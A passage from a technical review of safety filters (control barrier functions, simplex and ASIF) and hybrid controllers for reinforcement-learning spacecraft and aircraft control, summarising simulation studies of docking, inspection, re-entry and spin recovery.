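Here h′ is the rate at which h would change under the command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition, called a barrier constraint, requires that h not fall at the edge of the safe set, where h = 0. Further inside, h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If there is always an available command that satisfies the constraint, h is called a control barrier function.

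For spacecraft and many other vehicles, the acceleration is a linear function of the command, so each barrier constraint is a linear inequality in u. Finding the closest point that satisfies these inequalities is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

| | Simplex: switch to the backup controller | ASIF: smallest correction |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit safe set | Predict the next state and check whether h ≥ 0 | Solve the quadratic program with h |
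| Implicit safe set | Predict the next state, then simulate the backup controller from there | Solve the quadratic program with one constraint for each simulated point |

In the implicit ASIF, the constraint at a simulated point is

c′ + α(c) ≥ 0

where c is evaluated at that point and c′ measures how fast c would change there as the current state changes under u. The filter therefore also has to compute how sensitive each simulated point is to the current state.

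### The docking speed limit

The docking problem shows how this works in numbers. Suppose the deputy heads straight for the chief, with distance d, closing speed v and acceleration a towards the chief, so a is negative when it brakes. The speed limit gives

h = 0.2 + 2n·d − v

Since d shrinks at the rate v, the rate of change of h is

h′ = −2n·v − a

A deputy at the limit has h = 0 and stays within it only if h′ ≥ 0, which means a ≤ −2n·v. At 100 m the limit is 0.405 m/s, so the deputy has to brake at 2 × 0.001027 × 0.405, or about 0.0008 m/s². Its thrusters can supply 0.083 m/s², a hundred times as much.

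Now take α(h) = 0.05h. The barrier constraint becomes

a ≤ 0.05h − 2n·v

At 100 m and 0.3 m/s, h is 0.105 and the constraint allows an acceleration of up to 0.0047 m/s². If the network commands 0.002 m/s², the ASIF does not change the command. If the network commands full thrust towards the chief, the ASIF cuts the thrust from 1 N to about 0.06 N.

A simplex filter that predicts one second ahead would allow the full thrust, because the deputy would reach only 0.383 m/s. A second later, it would reject the same command, because the deputy would reach 0.467 m/s, and switch to the backup controller. The simplex filter intervenes later than the ASIF but more abruptly.

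The orbital terms have little effect on the braking the deputy needs. Only 3n²·x can change the deputy's speed, because the other two terms act at right angles to its velocity. In the worst case at 100 m, that term raises the required braking to about 0.0012 m/s², less than 2% of the braking available.

Both requirements grow with distance, but full thrust can meet them out to about 11 km. Even 0.1 N thrusters can meet them out to about 1 km, and the task ends at 800 m. If the speed limit is the only constraint, nearly every admissible state is therefore also safe, provided that the filter can adjust the thrust continuously. An aircraft diving towards the ground has a much smaller control margin.

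The timestep matters more than the orbit. At 100 m, a deputy that coasts at exactly the speed limit for one second exceeds it by 0.0008 m/s, because the limit falls during that second. If a command lasts ten seconds, full thrust changes the speed by 0.83 m/s, twice the limit. A filter must either account for the motion until it can next act, or act often enough that any excess speed is negligible.

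### Thirteen constraints at once

Real spacecraft have to respect limits on more than speed. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) simulated a deputy that turns as well as moves while it inspects the chief. An explicit ASIF enforced thirteen constraints at once, covering distance, speed, rotation, the temperature of one side and the battery charge. They also required the sensor to point at least 40 degrees away from the Sun, and the deputy to stay on a path that would miss the chief for the next 500 seconds if its thrusters failed.

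Some of these constraints do not fit directly into a quadratic program. Thrust changes the deputy's speed at once but its distance only later, so the rate of change of the distance contains no command for the filter to adjust. For collisions, the study replaced the distance with the stopping condition:

h = √(2 × a_max × (distance − 15 m)) − closing speed

The safe set for the obstacle is the same as before, except that the collision radius is now 15 m. The constraints on the Sun angle, temperature and battery had to be differentiated further before the torque appeared in them.

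The network issued a command every ten seconds, and the filter corrected it every second. Dunlap and colleagues trained ten controllers with the filter and ten without. They tested each on the same 100 starting conditions, using the filter only for the controllers trained with it.

| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Timesteps with any violation | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Over the speed limit | 4.2% | 0.001% |
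| Too close to the chief | 0.14% | 0% |
| Would hit the chief if thrusters failed | 0.99% | 0% |
| Sensor too close to the Sun | 0.50% | 0% |
| Over 5 m/s along an axis | 0% | 0.06–0.08% for each axis |
| Too hot | 0% | 0.007% |
| Time to finish | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |
| Total change in velocity (fuel) | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |

Both groups of controllers completed the inspection. The filter eliminated the most dangerous violations but increased fuel use by 46%. The comparison probably overstates the filter's benefit, though. Most violations without the filter were of the speed limit, and the reward did not penalize speeding, so those controllers were not trained to avoid it. A suitable penalty might have prevented some of these violations. The results also combine the filter's effect during the test with its effect on learning.

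The filter did not achieve zero violations, because the constraints sometimes conflicted. If one barrier constraint requires more thrust in some direction than another allows, no command satisfies both and the quadratic program has no solution. The study dealt with this by adding slack variables, which let the filter break a constraint at a cost:

minimise ‖u − u_network‖² + w₁δ₁² + w₂δ₂² + …, subject to h′ᵢ + α(hᵢ) ≥ δᵢ for each constraint i

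A negative δᵢ relaxes constraint i. The weights w were 10¹², so the filter relaxed a constraint only when necessary and by as little as possible. It could never relax the collision constraint. This priority is sensible, but the filter no longer guarantees that any of the other constraints will hold.

The filtered controllers sometimes exceeded 5 m/s along an axis, which the unfiltered ones never did. The study also sets a speed limit that rises with distance from the chief. This limit is looser than the docking problem's, but it reaches 5 m/s only about 620 m from the chief. The filtered deputies almost never broke it, so they must have been at least 620 m away in nearly all the timesteps when they exceeded 5 m/s. Since they had started within 100 m, the average violation rate of 0.2% probably comes from a few flights that went badly wrong.

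Engineers can sometimes tell in advance that two constraints might conflict. In this study, the solar panels face the same way as the sensor. The battery charges only when the panels are within 90 degrees of the Sun, but the sensor has to stay at least 40 degrees away from it, so the deputy can charge safely only within a 50-degree band. The filter kept the deputy within both limits. A wider exclusion zone or a weaker battery could make that impossible, even though each constraint would still be easy to meet on its own.

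### Errors in the model and the sensors

The filter computes h′ from a model of the vehicle, so its guarantee applies to the model. Suppose a leaking thruster pushes the deputy towards the chief at 0.001 m/s², and the network keeps asking for more speed. The ASIF in the docking example allows an acceleration of 0.05h − 2n·v, but the deputy actually accelerates by 0.001 m/s² more than that. Its speed settles relative to the limit where

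0.05h + 0.001 = 0

which gives h = −0.02. The deputy then flies 0.02 m/s over the limit for as long as the leak lasts. Its thrusters could easily counter the push, but the filter does not account for it. Engineers can lower the limit by 0.02 m/s in advance, provided that they know how large the error can be.

Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the deputy's sensors overestimate the distance by 10 m, the filter allows a speed about 0.02 m/s too high. If they underestimate the deputy's speed, it can exceed the limit by the full amount of the error.

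*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) used quadrotors in a caged hall to stand in for the deputy, the spacecraft that carries out the inspection. In most runs, 1 m in the hall represented 65 m in space. An explicit active set invariance filter (ASIF) enforced limits on speed and distance, including a minimum distance of 10 m from the chief, the spacecraft being inspected.

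To test the filter, they paired it with a conventional controller that steered straight at the chief. When the filter used simulated positions, it held the simulated deputy at 10 m, but the drone following that path strayed inside the boundary. In a second run, the filter received the drone's measured position, and both the simulated deputy and the drone crossed the boundary. Neither continued towards the chief, however, and the deputy settled at around 10 m. A barrier constraint should behave this way after a violation, because when h is negative, α(h) is also negative and the constraint requires h to rise.

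The filter was also placed behind a network that had trained without one. In the run with simulated positions, the filter often intervened to enforce the speed limits. The deputy used 10 m/s less delta-v than without the filter, but it no longer inspected every point. Enforcing a safety property with this kind of filter may therefore prevent the vehicle from reaching its goal.

With measured positions, the network's thrust commands chattered, and a separate filter that protects the drones had to keep the quadrotor away from the wall. There were only nine runs, all from the same starting position, so the frequency of these problems cannot be estimated. Dunlap and colleagues suggest using barrier functions that allow for disturbances, but they did not test them here.

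### Computing the correction in time

A correction is useful only if it arrives before the next command is due. Processors that can withstand radiation in space tend to be older and slower than ordinary ones. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) measured how long the network and several versions of the ASIF take to run on three commercial boards and one radiation-tolerant board. They estimate that the inspection task needs at most ten commands per second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each.

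On the radiation-tolerant board, the network typically took 0.03 ms. The table gives times for the filter alone, tested on random commands. The typical time is the average of the middle half of the measurements in safe states, and the longest time also includes measurements from states that may have been unsafe.

| Filter | Typical time (ms) | Longest time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.12 | 0.42 |
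| Implicit, simulated in 10 s steps | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Implicit, simulated in 1 s steps | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| Discrete, 1 s step | 4.2 | 17,362 |
| Discrete, 10 s step | 8.8 | 60,000 (stopped) |

The discrete version computes the state at the next timestep instead of a rate of change, which suits filters that act rarely. Its constraints are often nonlinear in the command, so it needs a general solver instead of one for quadratic programs. That solver usually finished within a few milliseconds but sometimes ran until the one-minute cut-off. A deputy moving at 0.4 m/s would travel 24 m in that minute with no new command from the filter. Dunlap and colleagues expect a better choice of solver to help.

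They conclude that all versions except the discrete one can run ten times per second on every board. The measurements support this for safe states, but on one commercial board an explicit filter once took 148 ms in a state that may have been unsafe. An implicit filter took 543 ms on another board. This figure may be a recording error, because the same filter never took more than 9 ms when it ran together with the network.

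A late correction is most harmful near the edge of the safe set, so the slow cases in unsafe states matter more than the averages. The longest possible time may also be longer than any time measured in a test. The study did not include radiation-hardened processors, the most radiation-resistant kind, which operators can use for long missions in high orbits.

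## What happens when a controller is trained behind a filter

A filter can also be active while the controller trains. It prevents most crashes during trial and error, which matters if any of the training happens on a real vehicle. But it changes what the controller learns, because the training data never include the results of the network's unsafe commands.

In the docking example, with the deputy 100 m from the chief, the ASIF cut full thrust towards the chief to about 0.06 N. During training, the simulator would return the next state and reward for 0.06 N. Commands of 0.1 N, 0.5 N and 1 N all lead to the same result, so training does not favour the smallest. A policy can get a good return by commanding full thrust all the way while the filter limits the speed. Without the filter, the same policy would hit the chief at about 4 m/s.

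A controller depends on the filter if it is safe and successful only while the filter is active. Engineers can test for this by flying the same trained controller with the filter on and off.

### Which command to record

When the filter intervenes, the training algorithm can record either the network's command or the one that the vehicle carried out. It can also subtract a penalty. In their 2022 study, Hamilton and colleagues compared five configurations:

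| Configuration | Filter during training | Command stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | network's | task reward |
| Baseline with penalty | no | network's | task reward, minus a penalty for violating a constraint |
| Filter only | yes | network's | task reward |
| Filter with penalty | yes | network's | task reward, minus a penalty when the filter intervenes |
| Corrected action | yes | the one carried out | task reward |

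SAC stores these together with the observations before and after the step. PPO stores the observation before the step, an estimate of the future return, and the logarithm of the probability that the current policy would choose the stored command. With corrected actions, the stored command is the filter's, which the policy might almost never have chosen itself.

Hamilton and colleagues describe a sixth configuration but did not test it. It would also store the unsafe command, with a simulated estimate of what would have happened if the command had been carried out.

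### The ablation study

An ablation study removes parts of a method one at a time to see what each contributes. Hamilton and colleagues ran one because they distrusted published comparisons. When they reran other groups' code, they found that some had given the ordinary controllers a wider range of starting states than the safe ones. Others had made the ordinary controllers learn to carry on after a crash, or had tuned the training settings only for their own method. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Many papers also reported only one training run, which could have been the luckiest of several.

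Their own study covered 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and configuration, with ten random seeds for each, or 880 controllers. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, with an implicit simplex filter, and docking in two and three dimensions, with all four types of filter. Each trained controller then ran 100 test episodes with the filter and 100 without.

The pendulum task was too easy to be very informative. PPO controllers trained behind the filter scored about 988 out of 1,000 whether the filter was on or off, except those trained on corrected actions. Docking was more informative. The table shows how often the PPO controllers docked with the filter on and off, and the share of timesteps in which they broke a constraint with it off.

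| Task and filter | Filter only: docked, on / off | Violations, off | Filter with penalty: docked, on / off | Violations, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 85% / 83% | 67% | 88% / 89% | 0.2% |
| 2D, explicit ASIF | 96% / 23% | 92% | 93% / 80% | 39% |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 92% / 34% | 84% | 73% / 46% | 36% |
| 2D, implicit ASIF | 96% / 19% | 93% | 95% / 77% | 43% |
| 3D, explicit simplex | 60% / 55% | 71% | 94% / 93% | 0.2% |
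| 3D, explicit ASIF | 68% / 54% | 82% | 89% / 89% | 0.9% |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 50% / 44% | 71% | 89% / 92% | 0.2% |
| 3D, implicit ASIF | 3% / 0% | 88% | 3% / 0% | 88% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers trained behind a filter sometimes become dependent on it, that this risk is always present, and that penalising interventions reduces it. Whether a controller becomes dependent varies with the random seed. In two dimensions, removing the implicit simplex filter cut the docking rate from 92% to 34% for controllers trained without the penalty, and from 73% to 46% for those trained with it. In three dimensions, the penalised controllers docked about as often without the filter as with it.

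The docking rate understates the problem. In the first row, the controllers trained without a penalty docked almost as often after the filter was removed, but they broke a constraint in two thirds of all timesteps because they had not learned to obey the speed limit.

The controllers trained with a penalty and no filter broke a constraint in only 0.1–0.2% of timesteps. Hamilton and colleagues rank this configuration first and the filter with a penalty second. They conclude that a good reward function generally matters more than preventing unsafe actions during training, but they recommend the filter with a penalty if training itself has to be safe.

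These unfiltered controllers also show roughly how much the results vary by chance. They were all trained without a filter, but a new set of ten was trained for each of the four filter types. In two dimensions, the four sets docked in 68%, 69%, 93% and 76% of test runs without a filter. Differences of 20 percentage points between two rows of the table may therefore mean little. The drops within a row are more reliable because they compare the same controllers with the filter on and off.

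### Why the penalty did not always work

The sizes of the penalties may explain why some penalised controllers remained dependent on the filter. In the docking tasks, each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001 and docking added 1, so 200 interventions in one approach took away only 0.2. Each timestep over the speed limit reduced the reward by at least 0.1, a hundred times as much as an intervention. But a controller behind a working filter never incurs this penalty, because the filter keeps the deputy under the limit.

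The filters did not all work equally well. The study scored every test with both penalties, even for controllers trained without them. In seven of the eight rows, controllers trained with the filter but without the penalties averaged between −10 and −36, even when tested with the filter on. The other terms in the reward cannot take an episode much below −3, so the deputy must have spent many timesteps over the speed limit that the filter was supposed to enforce. The exception is the implicit simplex filter in two dimensions, which averaged 2.0.

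The study's list of rewards suggests that the speeding penalty also applied when the penalised controllers trained behind a filter. If so, they would have learned the speed limit from the penalty only when the filter let some speeding through. This fits the results for the two simplex filters in two dimensions. Penalised controllers trained behind the explicit filter, which let some speeding through, obeyed the limit on their own, while those trained behind the implicit filter, which did not, still depended on the filter. The size of the penalty would then also matter a great deal, a question Hamilton and colleagues left for future work.

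In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used a much larger penalty. They trained controllers to steer a simulated point robot around obstacles to a goal. The robot could earn at most 20 points per timestep for progress. A large correction by the filter subtracted up to 100 points, plus an amount proportional to how far the command violated the barrier constraint. They tested each controller in 1,000 random environments.

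| Training | Reached the goal, filter on | Reached the goal, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When its filter was removed, the controller trained with a filter but no penalty did worse than one trained with no safety measures. This confirms, more starkly, the earlier finding that controllers can come to depend on their filters. Adding the penalty during training prevented most of the drop in performance.

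Training with the filter as well as the penalty made little difference, since 92.7% and 91.9% are too close to tell apart in 1,000 tests. The filter helped more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion. When tested without a filter, the controller trained with both reached the goal in 91.7% of tests, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the penalty alone.

Some researchers argue that controllers trained behind a filter can operate without one, and they had a humanoid robot climb stairs and avoid obstacles with no filter running. But a controller that fails in 7% of simulated tests is not safe enough to fly an aircraft without a filter.

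### Filter types and algorithms

Hamilton and colleagues found that the explicit simplex filter was the best one to train behind. They attribute this to its late interventions, which leave more varied commands in the training data, whereas an ASIF corrects earlier and produces many similar records. Training behind the ASIF led to successful docking earlier in training, but with lower returns. Given the leaks and the variation between seeds, the ranking of the simplex filters is less certain than the advantage of using a penalty.

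The implicit ASIF in three dimensions intervened in essentially every timestep. Three groups of controllers, trained in different configurations, had the same average score and episode length behind it, to the last digit reported. The filter had evidently taken full control, and the spacecraft docked only 3% of the time.

They also found that PPO benefits more than SAC from training with a filter. PPO learns from the actions of its current policy, so a filter that steers it towards success gives it useful examples. SAC rewards variety, and a filter prevents it from trying unusual commands near the limits.

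However, SAC barely learned to dock. In two dimensions, none of its configurations docked in more than 6% of runs, with or without a filter. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the designers of the docking reward chose its values for PPO. The comparison therefore mainly shows that this reward suits PPO.

PPO did clearly worse when it was trained on the filter's corrected actions. These controllers almost never docked, and on the pendulum without the filter they lasted 65 timesteps on average, while the others lasted the full 200. In docking, their commands were often more than ten times the thrust limit. One likely reason is that the training data do not contain the network's own bad commands, so nothing discourages the network from repeating them or making them more extreme.

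### Replacing, projecting or masking

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of keeping commands safe during training:

- **Replacement** swaps an unsafe command for a safe one, which can be a random safe command or the output of a backup controller. The simplex filter works this way.
- **Projection** picks the closest safe command, as the ASIF does.
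- **Masking** lets the network choose only from safe commands in the first place.

For continuous commands, masking needs a way to fit the network's full range of outputs into the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues rescale it:

safe command = (a − a_min) × (s_max − s_min)/(a_max − a_min) + s_min

where a is the network's command, a_min and a_max are the limits of the actuator, and s_min and s_max are the limits of the safe range. If a thruster can produce −1 to 1 N and the safe range is −0.4 to 0.4 N, a command of 0.5 N becomes 0.2 N.

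Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre. In the docking example at the start of this section, the deputy can safely brake with the full 1 N but accelerate with only 0.06 N. The largest safe range centred on zero is −0.06 to 0.06 N, so masking would remove nearly all of the deputy's braking.

The three methods were tested on a pendulum and on a quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane, with five training algorithms and ten random seeds each. All three used the same safe set, which allowed for bounded disturbances. None of the filtered controllers left this set during training, while the unfiltered ones still committed violations after they had stopped improving.

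On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe commands with random safe ones gave the highest average reward and the fewest interventions. Projection may have done worse partly because it tends to leave the vehicle near the edge of the safe set, where fewer commands are safe at the next step and a few unsafe commands in a row can leave almost no choice. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection without a solution, so it needed a fallback.

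Krasowski and colleagues also varied what the training algorithm stores, using nearly the same options as the ablation study. Storing the network's own command with a penalty for interventions gave the best results for both replacement and projection, and a constant penalty was enough. Storing the executed command improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement, especially for PPO. Replacement usually changes the command more, so the stored command is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. They recommend storing the executed command only for off-policy algorithms such as SAC.

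The two studies agree on penalties and on PPO's trouble with corrected actions, and both favour replacing commands over projecting them. But Krasowski and colleagues judged their filtered controllers by reward and how often the filter intervened, which does not show how the controllers would behave without the filter. Frequent interventions suggest that a controller depends on the filter, but confirming this requires testing the controller with the filter off.

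### Does dependence matter if the filter also flies?

A controller that depends on the filter may be acceptable if the filter stays on in flight. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training and flying with the same perfect filter need not reduce performance in the long run. A perfect filter, as the paper defines it, keeps the vehicle inside the largest control invariant safe set and never changes a command that would keep it there anyway.

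The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The best safe policy never triggers a perfect filter, so it earns the same return with or without it. Any other policy combined with the filter is also safe, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy. A nearly optimal policy in the filtered environment is therefore a nearly optimal safe controller, as long as the filter stays on. In simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and the final controllers performed at least as well as those trained without a filter.

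The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. An ASIF is usually not a perfect filter, because it limits how fast the vehicle may approach the edge of the safe set, even when the vehicle is well inside it. The theorem also assumes that training comes close to the optimum, which PPO with a neural network does not guarantee.

Still, recent work supports training a controller with the filter it will use in flight. *Turning Safety into Competence* trains robots to compete with each other behind filters, with no penalty for interventions. *FAITH* (2026) trains a filter together with the policy. It reports that when the policy's commands did not pass through the filter during training, the return fell because the policy had not adapted to the corrections. Safety also fell slightly. A controller trained behind a filter can also come to rely on it less. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive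 Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), which trained a simulated car to drift, the filter made large corrections in an early training episode and much smaller ones later.

A controller that depends on its filter may become unsafe if the filter runs late, receives wrong measurements or relies on an inaccurate model. Suppose the deputy is at the speed limit 100 m from the chief, and the filter stops working for five seconds. A controller that always commands full thrust would double the deputy's speed in that time, while one that has learned the limit would probably stay close to it. The filter's safety proof covers both controllers, but only the second provides some protection when the proof's assumptions don't hold.

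A dependent controller also triggers the filter far more often. In two-dimensional docking with the implicit simplex filter, controllers trained behind it without a penalty triggered it in 137 of 483 timesteps on average. Controllers trained with a penalty and no filter triggered it less than once per approach. Adding the filter after training barely lowered their docking rate, which was 91% with it and 93% without. The same was true of the other filters, except for the implicit ASIF in three dimensions, which cut the docking rate from 80% to 3%.

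## Combining a learned controller with a conventional one

A filter leaves the network in charge until it issues an unsafe command. Engineers can instead keep a conventional controller running all the time and let the network add a limited correction:

command = baseline command + learned correction, with |learned correction| ≤ r_max

Combining a learned controller with a conventional one is called hybrid control, or residual reinforcement learning. The conventional controller can already fly the vehicle, so the network only has to learn to correct its errors. If the correction is limited to a maximum size, r_max, engineers do not need to know what the network will do in every state, as long as they know how much harm a correction of that size can do.

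Combining learned and conventional controllers is an older idea than DRL. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes a NASA project in which a neural network adjusted the control gains of an NF-15B aircraft. In 2006, the network learned in flight while the flight control system simulated aerodynamic failures.

### From a limited correction to a limited error

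Suppose a baseline controller keeps the deputy at a target speed on its way to the chief. Call the speed error e. The baseline allows for the gradual fall in the target speed and also accelerates the deputy against the error, at a rate of k × e. If r is the learned correction and p is a disturbance, such as the push from a leaking thruster, then

e′ = −k·e + r + p

A Lyapunov function is a measure of error that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If it falls whenever it is above some level, the error must end up at or below that level. Here V = e²/2 works:

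V′ = e·e′ ≤ −|e| × (k·|e| − r_max − p_max)

The right-hand side is negative whenever |e| is larger than (r_max + p_max)/k, so the error shrinks until it reaches that bound, whatever the network computes.

With k = 0.1 per second, a leak of 0.001 m/s² and a correction limit of 0.001 m/s², the bound is 0.02 m/s. The deputy never exceeds the speed limit if it starts within the bound and the target speed is 0.02 m/s below the limit. If the network could use full thrust, the bound would be 0.84 m/s, about twice the speed limit at 100 m.

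In the same example, the leak causes an error of 0.01 m/s without a network. The network can remove this error with a good correction or double it with a bad one. To cancel a disturbance completely, the network needs a limit at least as large as the disturbance, which makes the guaranteed error bound at least twice as large as without the network. A larger k lowers this bound but also weakens every correction, because a constant correction r changes the speed by only r/k.

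The argument assumes that the thrusters can deliver the full command. A constant leak does not justify using a network, since a conventional controller can cancel it by accumulating the error over time. Learned corrections are more useful against disturbances that vary with the vehicle's state.

*Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system* (2026) derives the same kind of bound, ε/λ, where ε limits the part of the disturbance that the learned correction does not cancel. Without further evidence about the network, ε has to cover the worst correction the network could make. *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026) proves a related bound for quadrotors that holds with a stated probability. Its baseline controller can use gentler feedback when the learned model has a smaller error.

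### When the network gives the main command

Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, reverse the roles. They return to the spinning F-18 of the earlier PPO study, but now a conventional controller corrects the network:

command = learned command + ζ × sliding-mode command

Sliding-mode control combines the error, its rate of change and its accumulated total into one number:

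s = e′ + λ₁·e + λ₂·∫e

While s is zero, the error decays at a rate the designer sets through λ₁ and λ₂. The controller pushes s towards zero with a strength of K·√|s| + ε. This strength never falls below the constant ε, so the push can overcome any disturbance weaker than ε. However, the constant also causes chattering, because the push reverses direction each time s crosses zero.

Their Lyapunov proof requires

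ζ·ε > δ_max + d_max

where d_max bounds the outside disturbance and δ_max bounds the effect of the network's errors. As in the docking example, the conventional part has to be stronger than everything that could work against it.

However, ζ switches between two values. It is 1 when the error in angle of attack, sideslip or bank exceeds 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), and 0 when the errors are small. The thresholds for switching on and off differ slightly to prevent rapid switching. When ζ is 0, the condition cannot hold and the network controls the aircraft alone. Sayyed and Sinha argue that the network's errors are small enough there, but they chose the threshold from simulations. The equation in the proof also omits the limits on the control surfaces, so the proof does not cover moments when the aircraft needs more deflection than they can provide.

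In 1,000 simulated recoveries from random starting states, the hybrid controller had an average final error of −0.21 degrees in angle of attack, with most errors within half a degree. The tests varied only the starting state, not the aerodynamics or the wind, and did not include either part of the controller on its own.

Sayyed and Sinha compared the network alone, sliding-mode control alone, and the hybrid of the two in a spin recovery. The network alone was fastest, the hybrid was almost as fast, and sliding-mode control alone took 8 to 10 seconds longer. The network's commands chattered, while the hybrid's were much smoother. They acknowledge that the hybrid also had a filter limiting how far and how fast the control surfaces move, which the network alone did not have. Since the sliding-mode term is off near the target, this filter may account for much of the smoothness there.

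The hybrid controller helped more when the policy had trained for 10 million timesteps instead of 120 million. On its own, this policy overshot the target and left the aircraft yawing for a long time. Adding the sliding-mode term reduced the overshoot and stopped the yawing. All the results for the fully trained policy come from one training run, and none of the tests used real hardware.

### Adding to a controller or tuning it

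A spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere needs a controller that works in very different conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (Fabisch, Laux and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 1,640 kg vehicle that steers with two flaps and a set of thrusters as it descends from 93 km to 10 km and slows from 7,378 m/s to about 150 m/s. The air pressure on the flaps changes by a factor of about 100 on the way down, so a flap movement that does almost nothing at first has a strong effect later.

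The baseline is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which adds three terms that depend on the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. The weights of these terms, called gains, vary with speed and air pressure. Engineers calculated the gains for 21 points along the trajectory, and the controller interpolates between these values.

Fabisch and colleagues compared this baseline with three learned designs:

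- a network that controls the vehicle alone;
- an additive hybrid, in which the network's commands are added to those of the PID controller;
- a gain-scheduling hybrid, in which the network multiplies twelve of the PID gains by factors between about 0.5 and 2.

The additive network can move the flaps at their full speed of 15 degrees per second and use the full thruster range, so its limit is too loose for a useful Lyapunov bound. The gain-scheduling network is limited much more tightly, which gives engineers a known family of PID controllers to analyse. This limit does not guarantee stability, because doubling a gain can make a stable controller oscillate.

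All three learned designs outperformed the baseline under the conditions they had trained in. The gain-scheduling hybrid improved on it least but trained most consistently. The ranking changed when the conditions differed from those in training:

- **Starting attitude.** Changes of up to 10 degrees badly affected the network alone, and even small ones could not be assumed safe. The additive hybrid mostly deteriorated less, and the gain-scheduling hybrid was almost as reliable as the baseline.
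- **Mass distribution.** The baseline coped better than the learned controllers when the vehicle's axes of inertia were rotated.
- **Slow flaps.** The baseline's performance dropped sharply when the flaps responded at less than about half their normal speed. The network alone coped better, while the hybrids typically did about as well as the baseline.

The hybrids therefore inherited some of the baseline's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

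Fabisch and colleagues then trained both the network alone and the additive hybrid with varied starting attitudes, masses, inertias and flap responses. They selected the best controller from each of three training runs and tested it on 100 new combinations. A flight counted as successful if the vehicle followed the whole trajectory without leaving a safe range of angles.

| | PID alone | Additive hybrid | Network alone |
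|---|---|---|---|
| Successful flights | 79% | 93–94% | 98–100% |
| Angle of attack: median error | 0.05° | 0.05–0.07° | 0.10–0.12° |
| Angle of attack: error exceeded 2% of the time | 2.96° | 0.59–0.83° | 0.80–0.86° |
| Bank angle: error exceeded 2% of the time | 2.35° | 0.87–1.19° | 1.49–2.57° |
| Median thruster command | 0.3 N | 5.5–8.5 N | 5.0–6.3 N |

The PID controller was usually very accurate but occasionally made large errors. The learned designs avoided most of the large errors in angle of attack, but they used the thrusters much more. The network on its own completed the most flights, and Fabisch and colleagues suggest that the PID baseline limits the hybrid's success rate.

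They also tested task scheduling, which means choosing the training cases deliberately instead of drawing them at random. It did not work better than random draws, which led to success rates of 98–100%. Cycling through 50 fixed cases gave 95–98%, starting with the easiest cases gave 96–99%, and favouring those where the network was improving fastest gave 94–100%.

Starting with the hardest cases gave 0% in all three runs. Fabisch and colleagues planned to spend 12.75 million timesteps on the first stage, which concentrates on hard cases, but they stopped training after 5 million because it became unstable. If they stopped these runs too, the networks never reached the second stage, which may partly explain the result.

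One of the failed controllers had an angle-of-attack error above 0.67 degrees only 2% of the time, which is better than any network in the table. The simulation stops as soon as an angle leaves the safe range, so a failed flight contributes few large errors, and the error figures mean little without the success rates.

Fabisch and colleagues still consider the additive hybrid the most promising design, because the vehicle can switch the network off in unfamiliar conditions and fall back on the PID controller. They propose to detect such conditions by comparing them with the training data, but have not tested this. The fallback would not always help, because the PID controller failed in 21 of the 100 test cases, particularly those with slow flaps or rotated axes of inertia. Switching the network off in one of these cases could cause an otherwise successful flight to fail.

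Designers can limit the network further by letting it adjust only an autopilot's targets. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) does this for the airspeed, altitude and heading targets of a fixed-wing drone. Engineers can inspect each adjustment and switch the network off at any step, but the network cannot make the drone respond faster than its autopilot allows. On difficult paths, the network improved tracking only over long flights, and it made airspeed control somewhat worse and increased control activity.

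### Adapting without fighting the filter

If a hybrid controller is followed by a filter, the learned correction may work against that filter. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a small drone. The baseline controller uses dynamic inversion. It calculates the control surface deflections needed for a desired rotation from an aerodynamic model, so errors in the model lead to errors in the deflections.

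Raguse and colleagues train a network to continually update twelve estimates of the model's errors, four for each axis of rotation. The controller uses these estimates to correct its command, so the network affects the control surfaces only indirectly. The network replaces the fixed rule that conventional adaptive controllers use to update such estimates. That rule's guarantees usually require the errors to change slowly. A mathematical projection keeps the estimates within set limits, however fast the network updates them.

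Suppose the guidance system commands a bank of 40 degrees and the filter holds the drone at 30. The network treats the missing 10 degrees as an error in the aerodynamic model and raises its estimates to compensate. The filter blocks the resulting stronger command too, so the estimates keep growing.

The solution, called hedging, is to include the filter's intervention in the behaviour that the network expects. In simplified form, the actual and expected errors follow

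e′ = −K·e + correction + model error − filter's change

e_expected′ = −K·e_expected − filter's change

When the controller subtracts one from the other, the filter's change cancels out. The network then sees only the difference m, which follows

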